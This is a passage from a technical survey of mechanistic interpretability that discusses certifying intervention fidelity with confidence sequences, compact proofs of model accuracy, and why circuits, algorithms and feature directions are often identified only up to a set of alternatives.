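*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats an ordinary forward pass as a causal model in which the input is the only outside variable, with "no extra randomness inside the network". Holding everything else fixed therefore means using the same prompt. The researcher reruns it, overwrites layer 5 with the Colosseum values, and reads the output. Joshi and colleagues' formula for necessity, that the output on a given prompt changes when $S$ is set to zero, also takes only two runs to check. They leave open the question of when patching gives the true counterfactual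 in a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models). For claims about a fixed network's activations on a recorded prompt, determinism seems to imply that it always does.

Their warning does apply to other counterfactuals. "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" is about a concept, and many different edits to the activations may count as adding that recognition. Each edit has a definite result, but the results may differ. Similarly, "which change would have caused a refusal?" can have many correct answers, so the answer is a set, even though we can check each one by rerunning the model. Claims about what a model would have done with different training data are harder still, because testing them means training another model.

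Random word choice can also turn a single answer back into a range. Suppose a chatbot complies with a certain harmful prompt 60% of the time, and 30% of the time after an edit to its activations. It complied yesterday without the edit, and we want to know the probability that it would have refused with the edit. Compliance without the edit has probability 0.6 and refusal with it has probability 0.7, so both happen on at least 30% and at most 60% of the random draws. Dividing by 0.6 gives a probability between 50% and 100%. If the operator logged the random numbers, rerunning the prompt with the edit and the same numbers gives a definite yes or no.

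### Certifying the average effect of an intervention

Interpretability papers usually report an intervention score as a single number from a few thousand tests. Asiaee's paper shows how to attach a valid sampling interval to that number. The estimand is the $\theta$ defined above, so the analyst must state $\mathcal{D}$, $\Pi$ and the score in advance.

With a fixed number of tests $n$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that contains $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

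$$\hat\theta_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points either way. But researchers often check results as they come in and stop testing once the results look good. Each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A confidence sequence fixes this. It is a series of intervals, one for each $n$, that all contain $\theta$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. The simplest version divides the permitted error among the checks by replacing $\delta$ in the formula with $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, which sums to $\delta$ over all $n$. The analyst can stop at any time, but the interval after 1,000 tests is wider, at 9.5 points either way.

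The paper's preferred version is based on betting. For each possible value $m$ of the average, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that $m$ is wrong. After $n$ tests with scores $B_1,\dots,B_n$, the gambler has

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\bigr),$$

where each bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty is at most 5%. So the analyst rules out $m$ once the gambler reaches twenty dollars, and the interval consists of the values that remain. It shrinks quickly when the scores vary little. For example, if a simplified network agrees with the original in every test, the gambler betting against an average of 0.9 can gain up to 5% per test (the paper caps $\lambda_t$ at one half) and passes twenty dollars after about 62 tests. The Hoeffding version needs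 almost 900.

Asiaee first applied this to a small network that classifies handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. Its second hidden layer has 512 units, and four methods of simplification kept 64, 128 or 256 of them. Each test takes two images and overwrites some of the retained units, each with probability $p$, with their values from the other image. It does this in both the original and the simplified network and checks whether they still predict the same digit. Fidelity is the share of tests in which they agree. (This $p$ is unrelated to the $p$ in the toy network.)

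| How the network was simplified | Units kept | Fidelity at $p=0.5$ | Fidelity at $p=0.1$ | Tests needed to certify 0.90 at $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging units | 64 | 0.462 | 0.929 | 1,813 |
| Merging units | 128 | 0.483 | 0.956 | 131 |
| Merging units | 256 | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 |
| Dropping the units that vary least | 64 | 0.364 | 0.633 | Not certified in 10,000 |
| Dropping the units that vary least | 128 | 0.493 | 0.917 | 4,725 |
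| Dropping the units that vary least | 256 | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 |
| Dropping units at random | 256 | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 |

At $p=0.5$, no simplified network comes close to 0.90. The best result is 0.689, with an upper limit of about 0.74. At $p=0.1$, several of the same simplified networks pass easily. Of the 256 units, the test overwrites about 26 at a time at $p=0.1$ and about 128 at $p=0.5$, which leaves the network with an even mixture of two digits. The same simplification can correctly be called 99% faithful or 69% faithful, depending on the choice of $\Pi$.

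Fidelity can also depend on the choice of score. In a separate comparison at $p=0.5$, fidelity was 0.674 when the score recorded whether the predicted digits matched and 0.578 when it measured how far the predicted probabilities differed, and the intervals didn't overlap. At $p=0.2$ and below, the differences between scores were too small to detect.

The last row of the table gives reason to doubt that a high fidelity score is evidence of understanding. Deleting half the units at random requires no knowledge of how the network works, yet the result still certifies at 0.90 under mild swaps.

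The second experiment used GPT-2 small and the name-prediction task. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored a few attention heads to their values from the clean prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name came back, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Five circuits, with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads, scored between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the betting intervals extended about 0.005 either way. They certified all five circuits at 0.90 within 120 tests, whereas the Hoeffding version needed almost 1,900 for the largest circuit and couldn't certify the two smallest within 2,000.

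These answers are precise about how much each circuit restores, but an auditor can't tell from them whether the mechanism has 3 heads or 13. Asiaee writes that the method solves the estimation problem but leaves open the identification problem, which is whether an explanation captures the causal structure of interest.

The method lets auditors search for failures by concentrating on interventions that look likely to break the explanation. The estimand stays the same as long as they still sample from $\Pi$ some of the time and give the interventions they oversample less weight. In one case, this raised the number of tests needed to certify a good simplification from 64 to 131, so it is better for finding failures than for confirming success. Auditors who scan many components and report the best one also have to correct for that selection, for example by dividing $\delta$ by the number of components.

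### Proving a bound instead of sampling

A proof covers every input, including rare failures that a sample can miss. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how explaining a network's mechanism can reduce the computation such a proof requires. They trained 151 one-layer, one-head transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

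The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, so it attends mostly to the largest, and then it copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. To turn this explanation into a proof, the team wrote programs that compute a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, and proved that the bound always holds.

One of these programs checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers. For the input 17, 40, 3, 22, it checks simpler inputs that have the same largest number (40) and last number (22) and that fill the other places with numbers from the original, such as 17, 40, 17, 22 and 3, 40, 3, 22. The team proved that if the model gets all of these right, it also gets the original right. This check takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

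Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. For any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the proof assumes the behavior that would hurt accuracy most, as in worst-case bounds. The best of the shorter proofs guaranteed 70.2% accuracy, and others guaranteed about 28% or practically nothing.

Some of the loss arises because a short proof saves time by finding the worst case for two parts of the calculation separately, even when both depend on the same input number. The two worst cases may then use different values for that number, as with the running totals for the graded transcripts. Rearranging the calculation to limit this raised one bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

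As with Ladner and Althoff's bounds, a better proof would narrow these ranges, so none of them is an identified set. Short explanations that were more faithful to a particular model tended to give tighter bounds, so a tight bound is some evidence for the explanation as well as for the model's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways to judge interpretability findings, presents the method mainly as a test of explanations that researchers have found by other means.

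The main obstacle is that small errors add up. In these models, the pattern that determines attention consists almost entirely of one simple component, about 600 times as large as the next. But when the team simplified each underlying matrix separately and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy guarantee became trivial.

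Later work has extended the method to other small networks:

- Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, obtained useful error bounds for an MLP layer, which the first study's models lacked. They showed that the layer in a network trained to add numbers modulo 59 approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one rectangle under a curve. They could then bound the error without running every input.
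- Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects, for which two earlier papers had given conflicting explanations. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained models, three times faster than brute force. They couldn't get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations. That counts against those explanations, though not conclusively, since someone else might find a better proof.
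- *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tackles the need to write each proof by hand. It shows how to build one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one dictionary. So far, the bounds are useful only within single MLP layers. For a whole model they are vacuous, even though the main test model has just 33 million parameters.

Gross and colleagues suggested estimating how errors typically combine instead of considering the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, does something similar and outperforms random sampling. But the method gives an estimate without a guarantee, and the networks are untrained.

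Other proofs cover small regions around known inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* compared image-classifier circuits that had passed tests on sampled inputs with circuits that a program had proved faithful throughout such a region. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the sample-tested circuits were faithful across the whole region, compared with all of the proved circuits. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, but each took minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second.

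Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved similar results for attention in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had given two heads in the model's first layer the same label because both attend to an earlier copy of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each head's main target stays the same under every small change to the numbers that encode the prompt. At the smallest size of change, they could certify this for the first head on all 60 prompts, but for the second on only one. Single inputs partly reveal this difference, although the paper says they can't: on the unchanged prompts, the first head attended to the expected word all 60 times and the second only 36 times. The changes are far smaller than replacing a word, so the proofs don't show how the heads behave on a reworded prompt.

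### Claim types and their status

The table applies when the analyst has the weights and can run any intervention. "One value" means the claim is point-identified once the analyst states the inputs, intervention and score.

| Type of claim | Example | Status | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | A given kind of probe predicts refusal from this layer with 92% accuracy | One value | Sampling error |
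| Use of information | The model uses what the probe reads | Open on probe data alone | Which activations to change, and how |
| Average effect | Setting this head to zero lowers accuracy by 12 points on these prompts | One value | Sampling error, or none if the analyst runs every prompt |
| Effect on one input | Setting this head to zero changes the answer to this prompt | One value | Nothing, after two runs |
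| Counterfactual about a randomly chosen answer | The chatbot would have refused yesterday with this edit | One value if the random numbers were logged, otherwise a range | The unlogged random numbers |
| Fidelity of an explanation | This circuit restores 97% of the behaviour under this kind of patching | One value | Sampling error |
| Performance on all inputs | The model is right on at least 95% of possible inputs | One value | The gap between the true accuracy and what anyone can prove |
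| Importance, with no stated intervention | This head matters for the task | No estimand yet | Which intervention and score the claim refers to |
| Location of the mechanism | These heads are the mechanism | A set, unless the criterion admits only one circuit | Which other circuits also qualify |
| Meaning of a feature | This direction is the model's concept of honesty | A set, without further assumptions | Which other directions fit equally well |
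| Effect in deployment | The effect will be the same for real users | Open without an assumption about their prompts | How those prompts differ from the tested ones |

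## Circuits and algorithms when several explanations fit

A claim about the mechanism needs a criterion for what counts as one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a way to write that criterion down, which it calls an interpretability task. A task has three parts:

- $\mu$, a distribution of queries. These are the questions about the network that an explanation has to answer, such as "what does the network output on this prompt?" or "what would it output with this head set to zero?"
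- $\mathcal{E}$, the class of admissible explanations, such as all subsets of the network's connections.
- $D$, an error measure, which gives the distance between an explanation's answer and the network's real one.

Write $q(N)$ for the network's answer to query $q$, and $S_e(q)$ for the answer that explanation $e$ predicts. The error of $e$ is its average over queries, and the identified set contains every explanation with the smallest error:

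$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(N),\,S_e(q))\big], \qquad \mathcal{E}^*(\mu) = \arg\min_{e\in\mathcal{E}} L_\mu(e).$$

The task is identifiable if this set has one member, apart from differences that the analyst agreed in advance to ignore. The smallest error is worth reporting too, because a large one is a sign of misspecification. (How far above the minimum an explanation can be and still count is a separate choice.)

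### The two-pathway network in full

In the toy network, the input $X$ is 1 with probability $p$, $A$ and $B$ both copy $X$, and the output is $Y = A \lor B$. A candidate circuit keeps every node outside it at zero, so setting a node can change the circuit's output only if that node is inside the circuit.

The table shows how often each circuit gives the wrong output on five queries.

| Query | Real output | Neither node | $\{A\}$ | $\{B\}$ | $\{A,B\}$ |
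|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $X$ | $p$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $A$ to 0 | $X$ | $p$ | $p$ | 0 | 0 |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $1-p$ | 0 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | $X$ | $p$ | 0 | $p$ | 0 |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | $1-p$ | 0 | 0 |
| Average, equal weights | | $(2+3p)/5$ | $1/5$ | $1/5$ | 0 |

The top row shows the ordinary faithfulness test, on which three circuits tie, or two if the analyst prefers the smallest circuits. With all five queries, only $\{A,B\}$ has zero error.

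*Dead Salmons* shows that when some explanation in the class answers every query perfectly, extra queries can only shrink the set. If none does, the result can depend on how the queries are weighted. For example, if the analyst had allowed only one node per circuit, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ would tie at $1/5$, and giving more weight to the query that sets $A$ to 1 would break the tie in favor of $\{A\}$.

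It is also safer to finish the interventions before using the preference for small circuits to break any remaining ties. Suppose an analyst has only run the faithfulness test and set $A$ to 0. Both $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ still fit, so the analyst picks $\{B\}$ because it is smaller. Setting $B$ to 0 then refutes that choice, because $\{B\}$ predicts an output of 0 while the real network still outputs $X$ through $A$.

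### Duplicates and backups

*Dead Salmons* calls this kind of redundancy overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. It recommends richer queries as the main remedy. The other main source of ties is underspecification, where the class of explanations is so flexible that many of them fit the data, as with a probe that has too many parameters. The main remedy for underspecification is to restrict the class.

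Real networks also contain backup components. The paper that introduced the name-prediction task reports that GPT-2 small has attention heads that stay mostly inactive until someone switches off the heads that normally perform the task. Later researchers named this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

We can change $B$ in the toy network from a duplicate of $A$ to a backup by letting $B = X \land \lnot A$, so that $B$ is 1 only if $X$ is 1 and $A$ is 0. On ordinary inputs $A$ equals $X$, so $B$ is always 0, but every entry in the table stays the same. Setting $A$ and $B$ together also gives the same output, $A \lor B$, in both networks. So no experiment that sets these nodes and reads only the final output can distinguish a duplicate from a backup. Reading $B$ on an ordinary input with $X = 1$ does distinguish them, because a duplicate is 1 and a backup is 0.

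Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits in GPT-2 are active during normal operation and are not backups. But they tested each circuit with everything else set to zero, which is when a backup would switch on. They also found that the model drops to chance when they remove either circuit. This is better evidence against ordinary backups, but it doesn't establish that the model uses both circuits on normal prompts.

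### Turning a set into a report

An analyst can list the members of a small set. For a large one, a practical summary gives the components that appear in every member, those that appear in only some, and the smallest and largest value of a numerical property such as circuit size. For the two-pathway network:

| Evidence and assumptions | In every member | In some members only | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
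| Faithfulness test | None | $A$, $B$ | 1 to 2 |
| Faithfulness test, smallest circuits only | None | $A$, $B$ | 1 |
| All five queries | $A$, $B$ | None | 2 |

A component can be in every member without being necessary for the behaviour, though the two are easy to confuse. After all five queries, $A$ and $B$ are both in every member, yet setting either one to zero never changes the output. An auditor who wants to know what happens when a component fails has to measure that separately.

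The summary also drops information about how components combine. "None in every member, $A$ and $B$ in some" would also describe a set whose members were the empty circuit and $\{A,B\}$. Adding "every member contains at least one of $A$ and $B$" rules out that set.

The column for components that appear in some members is useful only if the class excludes circuits with unnecessary components. The whole network always passes a faithfulness test, so unless the class limits circuit size or requires every component to be needed, every component belongs to some member.

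### Counting explanations in tiny networks

Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first approach, they listed the circuits that reproduce the behaviour, then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate. In the algorithm-first approach, they wrote down an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values.

They scored algorithms using interchange interventions, which require two inputs, a base and a source. The algorithm runs on the base, but with one intermediate variable set to the value it would have on the source. The network also runs on the base, but with the neurons that supposedly hold that variable set to their values on the source. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the algorithm and the network then give the same output. *Dead Salmons* points out that this accuracy is $1 - L_\mu$ for a task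 in which the queries are interchange interventions and the explanations are ways of matching an algorithm to parts of the network.

Setting $A$ to 1 in the two-pathway network is an interchange intervention, and it helped to settle the question. Interchange interventions were not enough for the XOR network with 85 perfect circuits. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on that network, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. In another network trained on XOR, they tested all 56 ways of writing the function with AND, OR and NOT up to a certain depth, and four fitted perfectly, in 12 places. The circuit-first approach gave 59 circuits and 114,230 readings for the same network.

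One of those 59 circuits has 24 readings. In half of them, one neuron computes NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1), and in the other half it computes NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0). The neuron's activation falls as more of the inputs are 1. That description would cover both readings, but an analyst who has to label each activation "0" or "1" gets NAND with a cut-off of −0.003 and NOR with a cut-off of 0.321. The enormous counts of readings therefore come partly from the rule that every variable has two values, which doesn't affect the number of circuits.

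As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates. All the circuit-first counts in this comparison are too low because the team skipped the larger circuits and ignored gates spread over several neurons.

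They also trained a network with 784 inputs to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, each three neurons wide, contain 3,209 valid circuits. The earlier layers are too large to enumerate, but any valid circuit in them can continue into any of the 3,209, so if the earlier layers contain at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

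Researchers can enumerate the subsets of a small group of neurons, though they can't enumerate the circuits of a whole language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* enumerated such subsets after a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answers "Simba" when 18 particular neurons are removed.

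The new study used smaller models and two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final one is Scar. Each model answered 10 or 11 of the 20 questions well enough to include. For each included question, the study selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer "flips" if the model then prefers the intermediate answer to the final one. Overwriting 12 random neurons instead never flipped an answer.

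The study tested all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of the twelve neurons. In the last column, a value of 1 means the full group changes the model's preference just enough to reach a tie.

| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | Flipped answers with disjoint flipping subsets | Median effect of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 | 1.52 |
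| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 | 1.89 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 | 1.82 |

For the *Lion King* question, the smallest flipping subset has four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Disjoint subsets, which share no neurons, existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model had a small initial preference for its original answer, but for only 4 of the 13 where that preference was large. However, the researchers chose the cutoff between small and large after seeing some of the data.

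Some of these pairs may be two parts of the same mechanism, whose total effect is larger than necessary, rather than two different mechanisms. If the neurons' effects were additive, two disjoint subsets could each flip the answer only when the full group had more than twice the necessary effect. The medians are not far below that. In practice, a subset usually has slightly less effect than the sum of its neurons' separate effects, which makes disjoint flips easier. The pairs still show that flipping the answer doesn't require all 12 neurons.

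For the other nine questions with a large initial preference, any two flipping subsets share a neuron, but this doesn't guarantee that one neuron is in all of them. For example, the sets $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ overlap in pairs but have no common member.

These results concern only 12 neurons, selected largely for their individual effects. Neurons outside the group might flip the answer just as well, and the study would have missed them.

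An earlier experiment in the same study shows that the choice between zeroing and replacing activations also matters in a real model. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. For 8 of 10 questions, disjoint subsets of these neurons each produced at least half the full effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because these activations barely vary from question to question. They resemble the constant node $C$ in the network $Y = X \land C$. An auditor who used only zero ablation could have reported a family of circuits for capital cities without evidence that any of the neurons carry information about a particular capital.

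### Finding any algorithm in any network

Explaining a network as an algorithm also requires an alignment map, a rule that connects the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. The map rewrites a layer's activations as another list of numbers of the same length, without losing information, and assigns some of the new numbers to the algorithm's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one such map can exist even when the circuit and the algorithm are both fixed.

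Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, dropped that restriction and proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched to any network that solves the task, with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. The theorem has four further conditions:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, as with text.
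- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some activations that produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, suitably arranged, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The second condition means that a layer's activations uniquely identify the input, so an unrestricted map can be a lookup table. The table first converts each input's activations into the values of the algorithm's variables. After the analyst replaces a value with one from another input, the table converts the resulting combination into activations that make the network output what the algorithm would. This works regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

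Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps to see whether this happens in practice. They used the name-prediction task and open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on untrained models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the score can't be evidence of how they do it. With linear maps, accuracy roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's own progress on the task. In a different task, every kind of map, including the flexible ones, scored only about 50% for an algorithm that begins by copying its first input, probably because the maps were too small.

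When some explanation fits perfectly, allowing a wider class of explanations can enlarge the identified set but cannot shrink it. Allowing only linear maps is therefore an assumption that narrows the set, much as assuming monotonicity narrowed the bounds on the training course.

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. Nothing in the model uses this neuron. A separate direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

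For example, suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and the value along the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are $(-2,-1)$ and $(2,-1)$. An analyst takes the diagonal between the two directions and copies the value along it from "the woman" to "the man". The activations differ by $(4,0)$, and the part of this difference along the diagonal is $(2,2)$. Adding it to the man's activations gives $(0,1)$, which is plural, so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". Gender seems to control the verb, although by construction it has no influence on it.

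This case is easy to expose because the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter" without any intervention. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found such parasite features in pretrained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps that were only slightly more flexible than rotations.

### Whether realism or simplicity can break the tie

A realist would say that a network works in one particular way, however many explanations fit the tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a similar view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a trained network contains a unique, idealised explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", made of its internal computations. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at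 every layer and its outputs match the network's outputs.

In the two-pathway network, only $\{A,B\}$ meets this criterion. Circuit $\{A\}$ fails because it holds $B$ at 0, while the real $B$ is 1 whenever $X$ is 1. Circuit $\{B\}$ fails for the same reason. The criterion also distinguishes duplicates from backups. It might well rule out one or both of the GPT-2 small circuits, which Chen and colleagues scored only on the model's final answers.

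Realism helps less with algorithms. Comparing an algorithm's variables with activations requires an alignment map, and a lookup table matches perfectly on every ordinary input. The network's complete list of weights also matches perfectly, but nobody would call it an explanation. A realist therefore still has to limit the map, set some standard of compression, and check whether only one explanation meets these requirements. *Dead Salmons* makes the related point that someone who believes in one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

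*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem about unrestricted maps and concludes that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, but that few of them make good explanations. People usually want to know what a model will do on untried inputs or after more training. An explanation helps with that if it is simple, applies beyond the tested cases, and uses variables native to how the network works.

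Testing on new inputs rules out many lookup tables. When the 2025 experiments trained a map on one set of names and tested it on others, accuracy was low. The same kind of map succeeded on new sentences with familiar names, however, so the test has to be demanding. Testing on new inputs does little to distinguish between rival groups of neurons. In the 12-neuron study, the ranking of the subsets by effect was almost the same for rephrased questions as for the original (correlations of 0.97 to 0.98), so two subsets that are equally effective on one wording will usually be about equally effective on another.

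Preferring simpler circuits also has mixed results. It usefully rules out padded circuits and lookup tables, but it doesn't distinguish between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, and the correct circuit in that network was the largest one. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their networks either, and they question whether having one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

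### Searches find only part of the set

Any report on a whole language model has to rely on the explanations that a search happened to find. Chen and colleagues ran their search 20 times on the name-prediction task, first with different random starting points and then with the penalty for reusing connections.

| Search | Average number of connections | In all 20 circuits | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
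| Different random starts | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |
| Penalty for overlap | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |

Each new circuit can only shorten the list of connections common to all circuits and lengthen the list of those found in at least one. So, if all 20 circuits in the bottom row count as good enough, at most 11 connections belong to every good circuit and at least 7,382 belong to one or more. The true figures could be 0 and 20,000. Similarly, the size of the smallest circuit found is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest that exists. Repeating the same search tends to return similar circuits, so an analyst who wants a realistic range should deliberately search for the extremes, as the penalty does.

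Chen and colleagues found circuits that are much more alike than chance would make them, though they take the shrinking overlap as evidence against a common core. Twenty random sets of about this size would almost certainly have no connection in common, and together they would cover about 15,000 connections. The 11 shared connections alone score over 90%, and three of them score 86.7%. These three form a chain from the input through the first MLP and an attention head in the eleventh layer to the output.

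The spread also depends on the error measure. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues first required circuits only to prefer the right name, and the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their combined connections. When they required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure rose to 34%. A stricter requirement seems to rule out more explanations, though both figures come from repeated searches rather than a full enumeration.

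A good way to check whether a component belongs to every circuit that fits is to forbid it and search again. If the search finds a good circuit, the component is optional, but if it finds none, the component may be essential or the search may have missed a good circuit. When Chen and colleagues forbade all three connections in the chain, they found no circuit that scored above 80%. They then split the prompts into those that name the recipient first and those that name the giver first, and found good circuits for each half without the chain. The chain looks essential for the combined task but is optional for each half, so a claim that a component is essential has to state the exact set of prompts it covers.

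With any one of the three connections removed, the full model still scores at least 99.8%, but with any two removed it scores about 31%, so it usually prefers the wrong name. Removing one connection already breaks the chain, so the drop after removing a second must involve other routes that pass through the same connections. An auditor who removed connections one at a time would have reported that none of the three mattered.

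## Features and directions that are fixed only up to a family of alternatives

A feature claim specifies which direction in a layer's activations represents a concept. As with circuits, several directions can fit the same measurements, because an analyst can describe the same activations using many sets of directions.

Suppose a layer's activations $h$ are a weighted sum of feature directions. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $W$ and the weights are a list $z$, then $h = Wz$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

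$$h = Wz = (WM^{-1})(Mz).$$

The new directions $WM^{-1}$ and the new weights $Mz$ give exactly the same activations, so collecting more activations can't show which description is right.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations and an input gives $h = (3,1)$. An analyst who uses $(1,0)$ as the direction for formality and $(0,1)$ as the direction for politeness will report 3 units of formality and 1 of politeness. Another analyst uses $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and reports 2 units of the first direction and 1 of the second, since $2(1,1) + (1,-1) = (3,1)$.

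Two networks can also have identical outputs but different internal geometry. Suppose that making a sentence more formal adds $(1,0)$ to the activations and making it more polite adds $(0,1)$. We can build a second network that multiplies this layer's activations by

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and undoes the change in the next layer's weights. Formality still adds $(1,0)$, but politeness now adds $(1,1)$. To read off formality, a probe in the first network takes the dot product with $(1,0)$. In the second it needs $(1,-1)$, which gives 1 for the formality shift and 0 for the politeness shift. (Transformers also rescale activations between layers, which rules out some choices of $M$.)

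| Property | First network | Second network | Same for every $M$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read formality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dimensions that the activations fill | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Formality probe applied to the formality shift | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Length of the politeness shift | 1 | 1.41 | No |
| Cosine between the formality and politeness shifts | 0 | 0.71 | No |
| Cosine between the formality probe and the formality shift | 1 | 0.71 | No |

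Parallel shifts also stay parallel for every $M$. An auditor with one model can compute its whole column exactly, but the last three rows depend on which coordinates training happened to produce. A cosine of 0 is therefore weak evidence that a model treats formality and politeness as unrelated, because a model with identical behaviour can have a cosine of 0.71.

### What the outputs pin down

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves a limit on this ambiguity. Under one main condition, two language models with identical outputs can't have last-layer activations related by a complicated nonlinear distortion.

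The model's final step turns the last layer's activations $f(x)$ for a text $x$ into a probability for each possible next token $y$ (a word or part of a word), using a list of weights $g(y)$ for that token:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

Taking the ratio of two tokens' probabilities cancels the denominator. If a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities, then for any two tokens $a$ and $b$

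$$\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)^\top f'(x) = \big(g(a)-g(b)\big)^\top f(x).$$

If the layer has $d$ dimensions, we can choose $d$ pairs of tokens and make the differences the columns of matrices $L'$ and $L$. Then $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, $f'(x) = (LL'^{-1})^\top f(x)$, where the matrix $(LL'^{-1})^\top$ is the same for every text. So the two models' activations differ only by an invertible linear map, and the "yes" rows in the table hold for both.

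The condition is that the token differences point in enough independent directions to fill the space. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so it needs at least 769 tokens, and its vocabulary has tens of thousands. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, worked out what happens when the condition fails. Suppose the layer has three coordinates but all tokens have the same weight on the third. That coordinate changes every token's score equally, so it doesn't affect the probabilities and could hold anything, including a highly nonlinear function of the text. They proved that if two models give the same probabilities, the parts of their activations that affect the output still match up to a linear map, even when the models have different numbers of dimensions.

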